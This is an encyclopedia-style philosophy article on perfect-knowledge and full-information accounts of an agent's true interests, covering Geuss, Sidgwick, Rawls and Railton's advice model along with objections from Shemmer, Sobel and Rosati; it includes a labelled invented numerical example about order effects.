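# Perfect-knowledge accounts of true interests and the Marquis de Sade objection

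## What are an agent's true interests, and why look past what the agent wants?

In ethics and political theory, an agent's true interests are what is actually in its interest, whether or not the agent recognises it. The agent may be a person or a group, such as a social class. A perfect-knowledge account defines true interests as the interests the agent would have if it knew everything relevant about itself and its circumstances. Versions of this idea appear in critical theory, the tradition of social criticism that the Frankfurt School began in Germany between the world wars, and in analytic ethics, where philosophers usually call it the full-information account. The best-known objection is that someone like the Marquis de Sade, the eighteenth-century French writer from whose name the word "sadism" comes, might know everything and still want to be cruel.

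The political philosopher Raymond Geuss gives the example of a man who wants to spend all his waking hours drinking gin. Discussing the case in The New York Review of Books, Quentin Skinner traced this sort of behaviour to failures of judgement, whose possible causes include stubbornness, self-deception and false consciousness. The man knows what he wants and gets it, but it is bad for him. Anyone who equates a person's interests with his present desires has trouble explaining why it is bad for him. Yet the man may not lack knowledge, since he could know every medical fact about gin and keep drinking out of stubbornness.

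### Desires, needs and interests

An intrinsic desire is for something for its own sake, while an instrumental desire is for something as a means. Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (2014) describes a woman who wants snow in the mountains only because she has planned a ski trip there. By the time the snow falls, she has had to cancel the trip, so the snow does her no good. Philosophers who tie a person's good to desires therefore usually count only the intrinsic ones. Heathwood adds a case that complicates this restriction. A father wants to see top marks on his son's report card, and when they arrive this seems good for the father, even though he may have wanted them only as a means.

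Needs are different, because a person can have one without feeling it. In *The Idea of a Critical Theory* (1981), Geuss ties needs to successful functioning. *On Needs and Interests* (2006), a set of reading notes that quotes his text, gives the definition of the needs of "an individual or social organism" as the things without which it will malfunction. For example, sailors with scurvy needed vitamin C long before anyone had named it.

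Scurvy is an easy case, though, because everyone agrees on what a working body is. In *Human Needs and Political Judgment*, Lawrence Hamilton discusses a common analysis on which every claim of need has the form "A needs X in order to Y", and the force of the claim depends on Y. Someone who needs a house for shelter has a stronger claim than someone who needs a house in the country for weekend trips. Hamilton accepts this analysis for some needs, but he thinks others, such as water, nutrition, autonomy and recognition, are ends in themselves, with nothing further to justify them. This matters for Geuss's definition because a judgement about needs can be no more factual than the standard of functioning behind it. If a healthy, well-fed person never does any creative work, more facts about that person might not settle whether they count as malfunctioning.

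Geuss explains interests in two ways. To speak of an agent's interests is to speak of how its particular desires "could be rationally integrated into a coherent 'good life'". An agent also has an interest in satisfying anything that can reasonably count as a need, whether or not it has made any rational judgement about its life. The gin drinker presumably wants other things, such as company or a job, and constant drinking leaves no room for them. His body also has needs that gin does not meet. The drinking is therefore against his interests in both senses. If he wanted nothing except gin, he would have no other desires for the drinking to crowd out, and it would be against his interests only because of his needs.

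Geuss says that agents who are deceived or mistaken about their interests are pursuing "merely apparent" interests and not their "real" or "true" ones. Pablo Gilabert, in *Real Interests, Well-Being, and Ideology Critique*, points out that "Tony has an interest in working as a firefighter" can be a report on Tony's psychology or a claim that the work would benefit him. True interests are interests in the second sense, and Gilabert faults Geuss for not distinguishing the two.

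Geuss describes two ways to define an agent's true interests. On the perfect-knowledge approach, they are the interests the agent would have with perfect knowledge. On the optimal-conditions approach, they are the interests the agent would form in conditions free of deprivation and coercion and with minimally correct information. Geuss observes that an agent could hardly have either perfect knowledge or optimal conditions without the other.

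### Why critical theorists needed the notion

Geuss was writing about Jürgen Habermas and the Frankfurt School, whose project depends on a gap between what people want and what is good for them. *Critical theory in the Frankfurt School* quotes his definition of a critical theory as one that gives agents knowledge "inherently productive of enlightenment and emancipation". Agents are enlightened when they become able to work out their true interests, and emancipated when they are released from a kind of coercion that is "at least partly self-imposed", in words Geoffrey Hawthorn quoted in the London Review of Books.

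In Skinner's reconstruction, Habermas argues that people coerce themselves. They uphold institutions that restrict them, including the whole work discipline of industrial society, because they wrongly believe these institutions are indispensable to their well-being. Their own beliefs keep the restrictions in place, so in that sense they impose the resulting frustrations on themselves. If their interests were simply their present desires, a critic would have nothing to object to, because they already have the arrangements they want.

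Leiter (2025), in *How Are Ideologies False?*, ties ideology even more closely to true interests. On Leiter's reading of Marx, ideological falsehoods differ from the many other false beliefs everyone holds because they favour a dominant economic class at the expense of a much larger subordinate one. Leiter gives the example of the American commentator Tucker Carlson, who holds that existing policies benefit "elites" and harm everyone else. Marxists agree that an elite benefits, but they mean the owners of capital, whom Carlson leaves out. Neither side can show that the other has picked the wrong elite without a view about what is really in the majority's interest.

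Most of the mistakes that concerned Marx were about means. In his account of the French Revolution, the peasants and urban workers who did the fighting knew they were badly off under the monarchy, but they wrongly thought that the political liberties the bourgeoisie wanted would emancipate them too. Thomas Malthus, likewise, tried to persuade the poor that their poverty was necessary, not that they were comfortable. A perfect-knowledge account handles such errors well, because a person who had the missing facts about causes and effects would want the means that serve their existing ends.

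Mistakes about ends are a harder case. Gilabert describes workers who accept dull and stunting jobs because they think work is valuable only for the income and that people should look for self-realisation elsewhere. He holds that even if such a worker learned every relevant fact and still did not mind the job, she would have an interest in developing her talents. This is objectivism, the view that some things are good for a person regardless of their attitudes. A perfect-knowledge account is normally a form of subjectivism, on which a person's good depends on their actual or idealised attitudes. Leiter notes that subjectivists can reply that people would recognise such an interest if they knew more. Whether they would is partly an empirical question, which nobody has tested.

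Empiricist social scientists had a different complaint, that critical theorists claim to know what is good for people better than the people themselves do. Skinner considers this complaint mere complacency. Nobody thinks it sinister when a doctor tells a patient to act against a present desire. But the comparison is limited, because the patient already wants to be well. The doctor corrects only a belief about means, so a critic who tells people that their ends are mistaken is doing something more ambitious. A perfect-knowledge account offers some protection against that ambition in principle, because it defines true interests by what the agent would want if better informed, not by what the critic thinks. In practice, somebody still has to judge what the informed agent would want.

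### How analytic philosophers reached a similar idea

Lawrence Hamilton's *A Theory of True Interests in the Work of Amartya Sen* (1999) groups the Frankfurt School with John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick as theorists of true interests, and contrasts them with Jeremy Bentham, who started from people's wants. The grouping is surprising because the English utilitarians had no theory of ideology. Later analytic philosophers followed Sidgwick in starting from the ordinary flaws in people's desires.

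Perfect-knowledge accounts started from the desire-fulfilment theory, on which a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. The theory appealed to economists, who needed something measurable, and to philosophers who doubted that anything could benefit people if it did not appeal to them. Peter Railton, whom Heathwood quotes, held that a person's good must connect with what he would find compelling or attractive, "at least if he were rational and aware". Heathwood's example of a diner shows why that condition is needed. The diner longs for a slice of cherry pie, unaware that he has recently developed a severe allergy to cherries. Eating it is plainly not in his interest. Counting only intrinsic desires does not solve the problem, because he wants the pie for its own sake.

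The standard solution is to replace actual desires with informed ones. The diner would probably no longer want the pie if he knew how it would affect him. Sidgwick suggested defining a person's good as what that person would desire given a "perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual", of what getting it would be like, though he did not ultimately endorse the view. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), defined a person's good by the life plan the person would choose after reflecting carefully on all the relevant facts.

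Heathwood thinks the repair is unnecessary. He distinguishes what is good for a person in itself from what is good once all its effects are counted. On his view, eating the pie is good in itself for the diner, but it makes him ill and so frustrates many of his other desires, such as his desire to go on a hike. His actual desires therefore explain why he should leave the pie alone, without any need to guess whether he would lose his appetite if he were informed. The same explanation works for the gin drinker, as long as drinking the gin would frustrate his other desires. Leiter, by contrast, finds it implausible that actual desires could determine a person's interests, because those desires are subject to ignorance and irrationality. If Heathwood is right, misinformed desires alone do not force anyone to adopt a perfect-knowledge account, and its defenders need another argument.

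### Four things the account might define

So far "interest" has meant what is good for the agent, but philosophers have also used informed desire to define other things. Suppose the diner with the allergy has also promised the last slice of pie to a friend. Four questions about him now have different answers.

The first question is about his well-being, meaning how well his life goes for him. Eating the pie would be bad for him. The second is what he has reason to do. A normative reason counts for or against an action or a desire, even if the agent doesn't know about it. His allergy and his promise are both reasons for him not to eat the pie. The third is whether it is rational for him to want the pie. Given what he believes about cherries, there seems to be nothing wrong with his reasoning. The last is what is morally right. Taking the slice would wrong his friend even if he had no allergy.

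It is easy to slide between questions about a person's interests and questions about their reasons, partly because some plausible premises connect the two. Heathwood points out that if people have reason to do only what satisfies their desires, and always have some reason to do what is in their own interests, then it seems their interests must lie in fulfilling their desires. Many philosophers reject the first premise. Skinner cites Thomas Nagel and Martin Hollis as defenders of reasons that hold even for someone who, after the fullest and coolest reflection, has no desire to act on them. If such reasons exist, a perfect-knowledge account could be correct about well-being and still be wrong about reasons.

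An agent's true interests also differ from what morality requires. Gilabert, following Kant, treats moral reasoning as a constraint on the pursuit of one's own good, which implies that the two can conflict. Geuss insists that the criticism of ideology is not "moralizing criticism", because critics fault a form of consciousness for being a delusion, not for being nasty or immoral. On that reading, his perfect-knowledge approach defines what is in an agent's interest without guaranteeing that those interests are decent.

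Objections to perfect-knowledge accounts therefore succeed against some of these definitions and fail against others. A fully informed man who remained cruel would be a counterexample to the claim that informed desire determines what is morally right. He would be a counterexample to the claim about well-being only if a cruel life cannot go well for the person who lives it, which needs a separate argument. Showing that full knowledge could leave a person with several conflicting sets of desires would be more damaging, because all four definitions assume that the informed person would want something definite.

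## How is the perfect-knowledge definition stated?

Geuss's perfect-knowledge formula does not specify whether the agent must know every fact or only some, or whether the agent must imagine the facts vividly or merely believe them. It also does not specify whether what counts is what the informed agent wants for itself or what it wants for the less informed agent who actually exists. Utilitarian philosophers and their critics have been working on these details since the 1860s.

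### From competent judges to a stopping rule

John Stuart Mill's version, in *Utilitarianism*, compares pleasures. The more desirable of two pleasures is the one that all or almost all people who have experienced both decidedly prefer, leaving aside any feeling that they ought to prefer it. If these competent judges disagree, the majority decides. Mill expected them to favour pleasures that exercise the intellect and the moral sentiments. A fool who preferred his own life to that of Socrates would not be a competent judge, because he would have experienced only his own.

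Under Mill's test, informed preference decides which pleasure is better, but that preference may be other people's. Someone who knows both opera and card games, and gets more out of card games, can be outvoted. Mill also believed that people who give up the higher pleasures have already lost the capacity for them. Perhaps many have, but if that explanation is always available, no choice of a lower pleasure could count against his view. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, treats Mill's test as the inspiration for later accounts, which apply it to one person at a time. On these accounts, if someone fully acquainted with two options prefers one for its own sake, moral considerations aside, that option is better for that person.

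In *Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick considered a man who drinks champagne that is sure to disagree with him. The man foresees the bad effects, but they are "not fore-felt", so his knowledge does little to weaken his desire. Sidgwick's perfect forecast therefore had to be emotional as well as intellectual. But someone could have such a forecast of one desired object and still not know whether it was good for him on the whole, because it might have bad consequences. So Sidgwick considered defining a person's good on the whole as what he would seek if he foresaw, and fully imagined, everything that would follow from seeking it.

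Sidgwick found even this insufficient, because some conduct changes what people want. A man might slide into the life of "a contented pig" and never regret it. In Sidgwick's final formula, a man's future good on the whole is what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw the consequences of every course open to him and adequately realised them in imagination. His later contentment no longer determines what is good for him, because he compares the courses before his desires have changed.

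Rawls (1999), in the revised edition of his 1971 book *A Theory of Justice*, held that a person's good is successfully carrying out a rational plan for their whole life. A rational plan must fit the principles of rational choice, and the person must be able to choose it with "deliberative rationality", Rawls's term for careful reflection on the facts. A strong desire therefore counts for little if, like the gin drinker's, it would wreck the rest of the plan.

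Rawls put no limit on what the plan could contain. He imagined an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. Rawls would first look for another explanation, such as a neurotic aversion to company. But if this is the man's nature and nothing can change it, counting grass is his good by Rawls's definition, though Mill's judges would presumably have ranked other pleasures higher. Rawls did think that people generally enjoy more complex activities as they master them, and so tend to prefer chess to checkers, but he treated this as a fact about human psychology and kept it out of the definition.

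In an essay reprinted in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), the economist John Harsanyi distinguished manifest preferences from true ones. People's behaviour reveals their manifest preferences, which may rest on false beliefs, careless logic or strong emotion. A person's true preferences are those he would have if he had all the relevant factual information, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the state of mind "most conducive to rational choice". Harsanyi wanted to avoid a duty to satisfy unreasonable wants, but he also held that only a person's own preferences can ultimately determine what is good for that person. In his view, to call a desire bad for someone is to say that it conflicts with what that person wants at a deeper level. Harsanyi excluded antisocial preferences such as sadism in a separate step, when he added up the preferences of a whole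 society.

In *Interests*, Goldstick (2002) repeats an answer from his earlier work to the question of how much information is relevant. Things are in our interests if we would want them, on balance, once we knew so much about their effects that "no additional information about their potential effects would modify our desires further". We don't have to know everything, because we can leave out facts that wouldn't change our desires. However, the definition gives us no way to tell when we know enough, since another fact might always change them.

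Goldstick also saw that true information can change desires in the wrong way. Accurate knowledge of hospitals might give someone a phobia of them, but this would not make it in his interest to avoid treatment. Goldstick therefore counts only the regular way in which information produces desires, which is by showing that one thing is a good means to another. This excludes the phobia, but it also means that information can correct only a person's choice of means. On Sidgwick's account, a person could also lose an intrinsic desire by learning what its object is like. He observed that a thing may turn out to be "mere dust and ashes" when someone gets it, and a perfect forecast would reveal this in advance.

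### Railton's definition

Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) gives the version that later writers discuss most. Railton starts with an actual person, A, and imagines giving him unlimited powers of thought and imagination, along with full information about his body, mind, circumstances and history, including the relevant laws of nature. The result is A+, who knows himself completely and vividly and makes no mistakes in choosing means to his ends. Crucially, A+ then reports what he would want A to want, or more generally to seek, if he were in A's actual position, rather than what he wants for himself as A+.

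There are therefore two ways to get from the informed self to a person's good:

- Own-desire model: X is good for A if and only if A+ would want X for himself.
- Advice model: X is good for A if and only if A+, considering A's actual situation, would want A to want X.

Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. He wants to settle his stomach, and milk is familiar. But he doesn't know that he is dehydrated. Milk is hard to digest and would make both his stomach and his dehydration worse, whereas clear fluids would soon help him and even ease his homesickness. Lonnie-Plus, his informed self, knows all this and also takes into account how distasteful Lonnie would find the fluids.

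In the table, Lonnie-Plus still has Lonnie's dehydrated body. The doctor is an addition to Railton's example.

| | Lonnie, before information | Lonnie-Plus, for himself | Lonnie-Plus, for Lonnie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass of milk | Wants it | Does not want it | Wants Lonnie not to want it |
| Clear fluids | Does not want them | Wants them | Wants Lonnie to want them |
| A doctor's diagnosis | Does not want it, because he blames homesickness | Does not want it, because he knows what is wrong | Wants Lonnie to want it |

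Railton thinks the fluids are good for Lonnie because of the facts behind Lonnie-Plus's wish, such as the state of Lonnie's body, his tastes and the effects of each drink, and not because of the wish itself. He compares this with the radioactive decay of uranium. Someone who knew all the physics might put the probability of a certain rate of decay at one fifth. The physical facts would explain that judgement, not the other way round. In the same way, Lonnie's interest explains what Lonnie-Plus wants for him.

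These facts also help to explain how people fare. Tad, another traveller in the same condition, wants clear fluids, drinks them and perks up. He may have known he was dehydrated or just been lucky. Lonnie drinks his milk and stays listless, as he would even if he were convinced that milk was exactly what he needed.

### Why the informed self's own desires are a poor guide

Both models give the right answer about the drinks, because Lonnie-Plus is still dehydrated even though he knows it. They give different answers about the doctor. Lonnie needs to find out what is wrong with him, but Lonnie-Plus already knows, so he does not want a diagnosis. The own-desire model therefore implies that a diagnosis would not be good for Lonnie, which is absurd. Railton makes the point about information in general. A+ presumably wants no more information for himself, because he knows there is none left to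 get.

Philosophers call this kind of mistake the conditional fallacy. It means explaining something by what would be true under an imagined condition that would itself change the thing being explained. Here, the thing being explained is the set of desires that suit an ignorant person, and the imagined condition removes the ignorance.

A defender of the own-desire model could reply that the model should define only what is intrinsically good for Lonnie. On this view, a diagnosis is good only as a means to a settled stomach, which Lonnie-Plus still wants. This reply fails if learning is ever good for its own sake, because A+ has nothing left to learn. It also fails where knowledge brings new tastes. Shemmer's *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (2011) describes an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and the joy of proving complicated theorems.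 The informed self wants a hard mathematical problem for its own sake, but such a problem has little to do with what would make a good life for the labourer.

The advice model avoids both results. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is ignorant of his condition, so he wants Lonnie to want a diagnosis. The labourer's informed self can still want theorems for himself while wanting the labourer to have something the labourer could enjoy. Railton admits that A+ may be psychologically unable to set his own desires aside when he thinks about A. He compares this to the way an instrument can disturb what it measures, since merely reflecting on a preference can alter it. He concludes that people should be cautious in saying what someone's interests are, but not that there are no such interests.

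Philosophers who write about reasons for action face the same choice between an "advice model" and an "example model". Michael Smith defended the advice model, arguing that people have reason to do what they would advise themselves to do if they were rational. Johnson (1997), in *Reasons and Advice for the Practically Rational*, defends the example model, on which people have reason to do what they would be motivated to do if they were rational. Johnson objects that tying reasons to advice loses the connection between reasons and motivation that such theories set out to capture. Tubert, in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, replies that the advice depends so heavily on the actual agent's psychology that it can support only reasons connected to that agent's motivation.

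A similar worry applies to well-being, since A might not care what A+ wants for him, though Railton expects that he usually would. Someone who became vividly convinced that, with full information, he would not want himself to want X would probably feel that this counted against acting on the desire. Railton concedes that logic may not require this reaction, which may be "merely psychological". That seems enough for Lonnie, because he already wants to feel better.

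### Four readings of the advice model

Railton doesn't say what standard A+ should use when forming wishes for A, and Shemmer argues that the definition needs one. People often want others to have desires that do those others no good. A man may want his neighbour to want to clean their shared path more often because he himself likes a clean path. An informed self who wanted leisure for himself and hard work for his actual self might just have a perverse wish to see his actual self suffer. Making A+ benevolent would not help, because being benevolent towards A means aiming at A's well-being, which is what the definition should explain.

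Shemmer therefore sets three conditions. A+'s wishes for A must be reasonable. A, or someone A has good reason to trust, must in principle be able to see the justification for those wishes. The procedure must also give a definite answer. He then tries four readings of the advice model.

If the model is taken literally, A+ wants A to have a different desire now. Suppose A is about to drink what he thinks is gin but is really bitter lemonade, which he dislikes. If he suddenly wanted not to drink it, without new information or a change of plan, that would be an inexplicable break in his psychology. A+ could reasonably want such a break only in extreme cases, where the alternative was worse. So in ordinary cases A+ could want for A little more than A already wants, and the model would imply that the lemonade is good for him.

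Shemmer argues that A+'s wishes have to make sense before anyone knows what A's good is, because they define that good. This is his reply to a possible objection that nobody has to implement the wishes, since they are only a way of describing A's good. His argument depends on A+ wanting A to want something. If A+ merely wanted the glass to stay full, he would not be wishing a psychological break on anyone, but he would still need a standard for his wishes.

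Shemmer next supposes that A+ imagines A with all of A+'s information. A's change of desire would then be easy to explain. But an A who knew everything that A+ knows would be A+, and his good would be A+'s good, so the labourer's good would again involve theorems.

On another reading, which Shemmer calls the disclosure advice model, A+ assumes that A will learn of A+'s wish. If A wants to have whatever desires his informed self recommends, he could naturally come to have the recommended desire. This reading avoids the psychological break, but A+ still has no standard for deciding which desires to recommend, so Shemmer rejects it too.

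On the reading he keeps, A+ may want A to have a desire only if it would be rational for A to adopt it on learning of A+'s wish. This requires a justification that A+ could give to A or to someone A could trust. The standard works well when A mistakes petrol for gin, since A could check the glass and already wants to stay alive, but it works badly for new experiences. Suppose A has eaten only chocolate ice cream, and A+ has tried vanilla and loves it. The experience caused A+'s preference, but doesn't justify it to A unless vanilla serves some goal that A has or should have.

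Shemmer finds two further limits. A+ might report that mango gives exactly the delight A once got from some ice cream, but nobody could check that the two experiences feel the same. A+'s tastes may also change over time, so advice that followed them would not give a definite account of what is good for A.

Shemmer considers the surviving reading coherent but thinks it conflicts with what people ordinarily believe. Suppose a man in the mood for an action film sees the latest Bond, which is a good action film, and has a terrible time. He would have loved a drama. Almost anyone would say the drama would have been better for him, yet no information he could have obtained beforehand would have justified choosing it. Shemmer concludes that either the analysis or the ordinary belief must be rejected.

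Sobel's earlier defence of informed desires suggests a reply. If someone would like butter pecan ice cream on trying it, it suits him even if he has no desire for it now. A parent who says "try it, you might like it" is appealing to this sort of fact. Shemmer anticipates this reply. If the reply relies on a standing desire for pleasure, he thinks it brings back a notion that the desire theory had promised to explain. If it relies on a preference the person would have after tasting the ice cream, he doesn't have that preference yet, so it cannot be what makes the ice cream good for him.

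But a perfect-knowledge account appeals from the start to preferences the person does not yet have, so a defender of Railton could reject that last step. The defender could also question the requirement that A be able to accept the advice. A+ is imaginary and never speaks to A, and it is not obvious why A+ should give up a wish he has on A's behalf merely because A would have no reason to believe him.

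### What the informed self has to know

Every version has to specify how much the informed self knows. The philosopher Richard Brandt tested desires by exposing them to facts, a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. He used only available information, meaning the accepted science of the day, publicly accessible evidence and logic. Goldstick objects that nothing is in a person's true interests merely because current science is wrong about its effects. People often do research to find out what is in their interests. On Brandt's standard, the sailors with scurvy would have had no interest in citrus fruit until someone had evidence that it worked. Goldstick allows that what is probably in someone's interests depends on the available evidence. Brandt's limit makes more sense for rational desire, his main subject, than for interests, since sailors who had never heard of the cure were not irrational.

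Other writers require less than all the facts. According to Sobel, Bernard Williams asked only that the agent have no false beliefs, and David Lewis asked only for completely accurate powers of imagination. Lewis's condition reflects the demand for vividness that goes back to Sidgwick's champagne drinker. David Enoch had argued that subjectivists have no good reason to prefer informed desires to actual ones. On his argument, checking the batteries in a watch makes sense because there is already a correct time for the watch to show, but subjectivists deny that there is a correct answer about a person's good apart from desires. Sobel thinks Lewis's condition explains why anyone should prefer informed desires.

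Sobel replies that the informed self has independent facts to get right, namely what each option would be like. A person who wants something under a false impression of it does not, in a sense, want the thing as it really is. This is a good reason to require vivid acquaintance, but the requirement makes the standard very demanding. Philosophers including Sobel have doubted whether one person could be vividly acquainted with every life open to them.

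The effect of requiring freedom from errors of reasoning depends on what counts as an error. Railton requires only that A+ make no mistakes about means, so having an odd or pointless end does not itself count as an error. If being rational also meant wanting what one has good reason to want, the definition would first need a theory of good reasons. Harsanyi's "state of mind most conducive to rational choice" could mean either a calm mind or a mind with sensible ends, though he seems to have been thinking mainly of the disturbing effects of strong emotion.

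It is harder to decide whether facts about value count as information. Goldstick admits only "value-neutral" information, meaning that having it does not logically entail caring about anything in particular. Sidgwick likewise remarked that his formula involved only actual and hypothetical facts and no judgement of value, although he thought including a dictate of reason was closer to common sense.

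The definition excludes evaluative facts because including them would make it circular. Suppose A+'s information included the fact that learning Greek would be good for A. On the advice model, learning Greek is good for A if and only if A+ would want A to want it. But A+ would want this because he knew that it was good for A. To work out what A+ wants, one would first have to know what is good for A, which the definition is supposed to tell us. The biconditional could still be true, but objectivists could accept it too. Someone who thinks that learning is good for people whatever their attitudes can agree that a well-disposed person who knew this would want it for A. Excluding evaluative facts removes the circularity, but the definition alone does not guarantee that a fully informed person will want anything in particular.

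Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, argues that the definition can become circular again even without evaluative facts. In Zhuang's example, David is miserable in a foreign country and wants to turn on the radio, which has only boring news. He does not know that there is a music festival near his apartment. Zhuang argues that observers may already need to know that music is intrinsically good for David to predict that his informed self would want him to go. They could instead rely on David's present love of music, but then his good would depend on his present state of mind, and the method would fail for someone who had never heard music. They could also rely on the love of music he would acquire with full information, but that might give the actual David no reason to go.

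The charge of circularity seems to confuse how observers find out what is good for David with what makes it good for him. There could be a truth about how he would respond to the facts, even though other people may be unable to predict it. Zhuang considers this answer and replies that David's good would then depend on what David thinks is good for him. But wanting something is different from thinking it good. The definition is not circular if the informed David can want his actual self to go to the festival simply because of what he knows about it and about himself, without first judging that going would be good for him.

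## Would full knowledge give a person one settled set of desires?

Even if Railton's definition is not circular, it works only if there is something definite that the fully informed person would want. Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the hope of constructing such an informed vantage point is misguided. Velleman (1988) had already raised a related doubt in *Brandt's Definition of Good*, and Connie Rosati and Don Loeb published criticisms in 1995. In 2009, Sobel wrote that all four had thought the informed self would need a perfect forecast of the kind Sidgwick described. None of them could see how anyone could have such a forecast for every life they might lead.

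### What it takes to compare two lives

Lonnie-Plus needs only a few facts about milk and dehydration, but someone choosing between becoming a nun and becoming a war reporter needs to know what each life would be like for her, since that is a large part of why she might want either one. A description may not convey this. A childless man can read about how little parents sleep and how much they worry, and still not know what it would be like to love his own child.

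*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, an online essay by crazy88 and a co-author, considers whether Sobel's objections also affect a proposal for AI systems. It identifies two claims behind his argument. The first is that a person can evaluate some lives only by experiencing them, and the second is that experiencing one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias.

The first claim does not require experience to be mysterious. In *Phenomenal Well-Being* (2006), a thesis that adapts Railton's procedure, Campbell allows that what people learn by living through something may be ordinary physical information represented in a special way. The informed self would still need to represent the information that way.

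Living a certain kind of life does not always put a person in the best position to judge it, because experience can also mislead. In the discussion below the essay, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky remarks that if he were addicted to heroin he would think heroin an excellent idea, and that this is no reason to give him any. He would prefer an informed self that knew how strong an addict's craving is without feeling it, though he admits that this leaves a hard problem unsolved. Heroin is an easy case because most people are already sure that the addict's enthusiasm is a symptom of the addiction. It is much less clear whether the nun's devotion has corrupted her judgement of the religious life or made her able to judge it.

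### The serial and amnesia versions

If descriptions are not enough, the informed self has to live the lives, and it cannot live them all at once. Shemmer, who accepts this part of the argument, points out that experiencing an event from one point of view excludes experiencing it from a conflicting one. The informed self must therefore live them one after another, either remembering or forgetting the earlier ones.

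On the serial version, the informed self lives each possible life in turn and remembers the earlier ones. Sobel objects that these memories change how it experiences the later lives. Someone who remembers many first kisses cannot experience another as a person who has never kissed anyone would. Campbell gives the example of a man whose possible lives all include 1963. In several of them President Kennedy is assassinated, but the news would shock the informed self only the first time. By the twelfth life, the informed self learns what that life is like for someone who has already lived eleven others, which is not an option the actual man has. Loeb added that repetition might make the informed self bored, bitter or indifferent.

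The amnesia version removes these effects. The informed self forgets each life before starting the next, so it experiences each life's first kiss as its first. After it has lived them all, its memories return and it compares the lives. Sobel now objects to the comparison, because suddenly remembering a life from one evaluative standpoint may be very unlike living it from another. Suppose a man has lived one life as a devout believer and another as a cheerful atheist. When his memories return, he remembers how much prayer once meant to him, but also that he found it absurd. That second memory, which the believer never had, may prevent him from judging the believer's life fairly.

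Campbell replies that the informed self could revisit each life as often as it liked and compare the lives two at a time, with a perfect memory of how every moment had felt. This would deal with forgetting and hasty impressions. But Campbell concedes that nobody could fully appreciate, at the same moment, a philanthropist's delight in relieving suffering and a sadist's delight in causing it. By going back and forth, the informed self gets two accurate impressions at different times. It still has to rank them from some standpoint, and the ranking may depend on which standpoint it takes.

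Rosati reached a similar conclusion by considering what sort of person could rank the lives. Norlin (1995), reviewing *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, explains her point by contrasting a choice between lives with a choice between ice cream flavours. Choosing liquorice over peach leaves a person's tastes as they were, but choosing whether to spend her life caring about other people's feelings or stubbornly ignoring them means deciding which of her sensibilities to develop and which to stifle. Normally, a person can fully appreciate the first life only if she is already sympathetic, and the second only if she is already insensitive. An informed self who could appreciate both would be so changeable that it might have no character of its own from which to prefer one. Norlin objects that Rosati shows only that such a being is hard to imagine, not that it is impossible.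 That is fair, but a perfect-knowledge account needs the being to have a preference as well as to be possible.

Two of Sobel's further objections seem weaker. He suggested that the amnesia procedure might drive the informed self mad, and that if defenders required it to stay sane, any self that met this requirement might be too different from the original person. He also suggested that an informed self who had known far better lives might judge the actual person better off dead, much as people might judge their own lives after severe brain damage. Both are guesses about the psychology of someone unlike anyone who has ever existed, and a defender can guess differently. For example, an informed self who pitied the actual person might wish them a better life, if one were available.

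### Too many informed selves

Even if the procedure works, it has to start from some point in a person's life, and people change. Campbell illustrates what Sobel called the problem of "too many voices" with Susan, who is now fifty. Her informed self might differ depending on whether the procedure started with Susan at five, at twenty or at fifty. If only someone with a whole life behind her is qualified to judge, it should start with Susan at the end of her life, but she has many possible futures and so many possible final selves. Choosing one of these Susans looks arbitrary, and combining their verdicts requires a way to weigh the younger Susan's preferences against the older Susan's. The claim that they would all agree once informed would need its own argument.

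Holding the starting point constant does not solve the problem either. Velleman observed that nobody is capable of knowing everything, so a person would have to change psychologically to do so, and "there may be many different alterations that would do the trick". These might produce different desires. Shemmer imagines an informed self who undergoes a religious conversion that the information permits but does not require. Another informed self could start from the same person, learn the same facts, reason just as well and remain unconverted.

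An example with invented numbers shows how the order in which someone experiences different lives could matter by itself. Nadia is twenty-two and could either farm on a remote island or work as an emergency doctor in a large city. Out of ten, the farm scores 9 for calm and 2 for excitement, while the city scores 2 for calm and 9 for excitement. Nadia starts out caring equally about calm and excitement, so each has a weight of 0.5. The first life she tries shifts 0.2 of the weight towards whichever of the two that life offers more of. The second shifts only 0.1 back, because by then she is more set in her ways. The example assumes that she gets an accurate impression of both lives in either order, which sets Sobel's other objections aside.

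| Order of acquaintance | Final weights (calm, excitement) | Farm | City | Final preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm, then city | 0.6, 0.4 | 6.2 | 4.8 | Farm |
| City, then farm | 0.4, 0.6 | 4.8 | 6.2 | City |

The farm's score in the top row, for example, is 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.2. The two final Nadias know the same facts about both lives, and each knows that the opposite order would have reversed her preference. Neither has made a mistake. The advice model does not resolve the conflict, because the two would recommend different lives to the actual Nadia.

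Read literally, the definition does not determine which life is better for her, because she would have no single preference with full knowledge. Nor does the disagreement show that the two lives are equally good. Suppose the farm had a better house, which raised its score by half a point in both orders. The two Nadias would still disagree, by 6.7 to 4.8 in one case and 5.3 to 6.2 in the other. If disagreement meant equality, the city would be exactly as good as both the plain farm and the improved one. The two farms would then have to be equally good, yet both Nadias prefer the improved one.

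Averaging the scores avoids this contradiction, since the plain farm ties with the city at 5.5 and the improved farm wins with 6.0. However, this assumes that both orders deserve equal weight and that a point from one Nadia is equal to a point from the other. The remaining option is to choose an order. Starting with the city because she grew up in one, for example, would let an accident of upbringing determine what is good for her.

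People who test food handle order effects quite well. Sobel describes how careful ice cream testers might cleanse the taster's palate between flavours and vary the order of tasting. These precautions work because the taster's preferences stay much the same from one spoonful to the next. But after years on the island, Nadia could regain her original preferences only by losing her memory of those years, and without that memory she could not compare the two lives.

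### Would the informed self have any authority?

Rosati also argued that even an informed self with a clear preference might have no authority over the actual person. She assumes that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. Learning that you would want something if you were fully informed should therefore motivate you to some degree, even if the thing itself still does not appeal to you. Norlin's example is a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her informed self must be able to empathise with them to understand how uncomfortable this makes them. If the woman herself lacks empathy, the informed self's wishes may mean nothing to her. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate does not have to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of her who is obsessed with chocolate would want her to.

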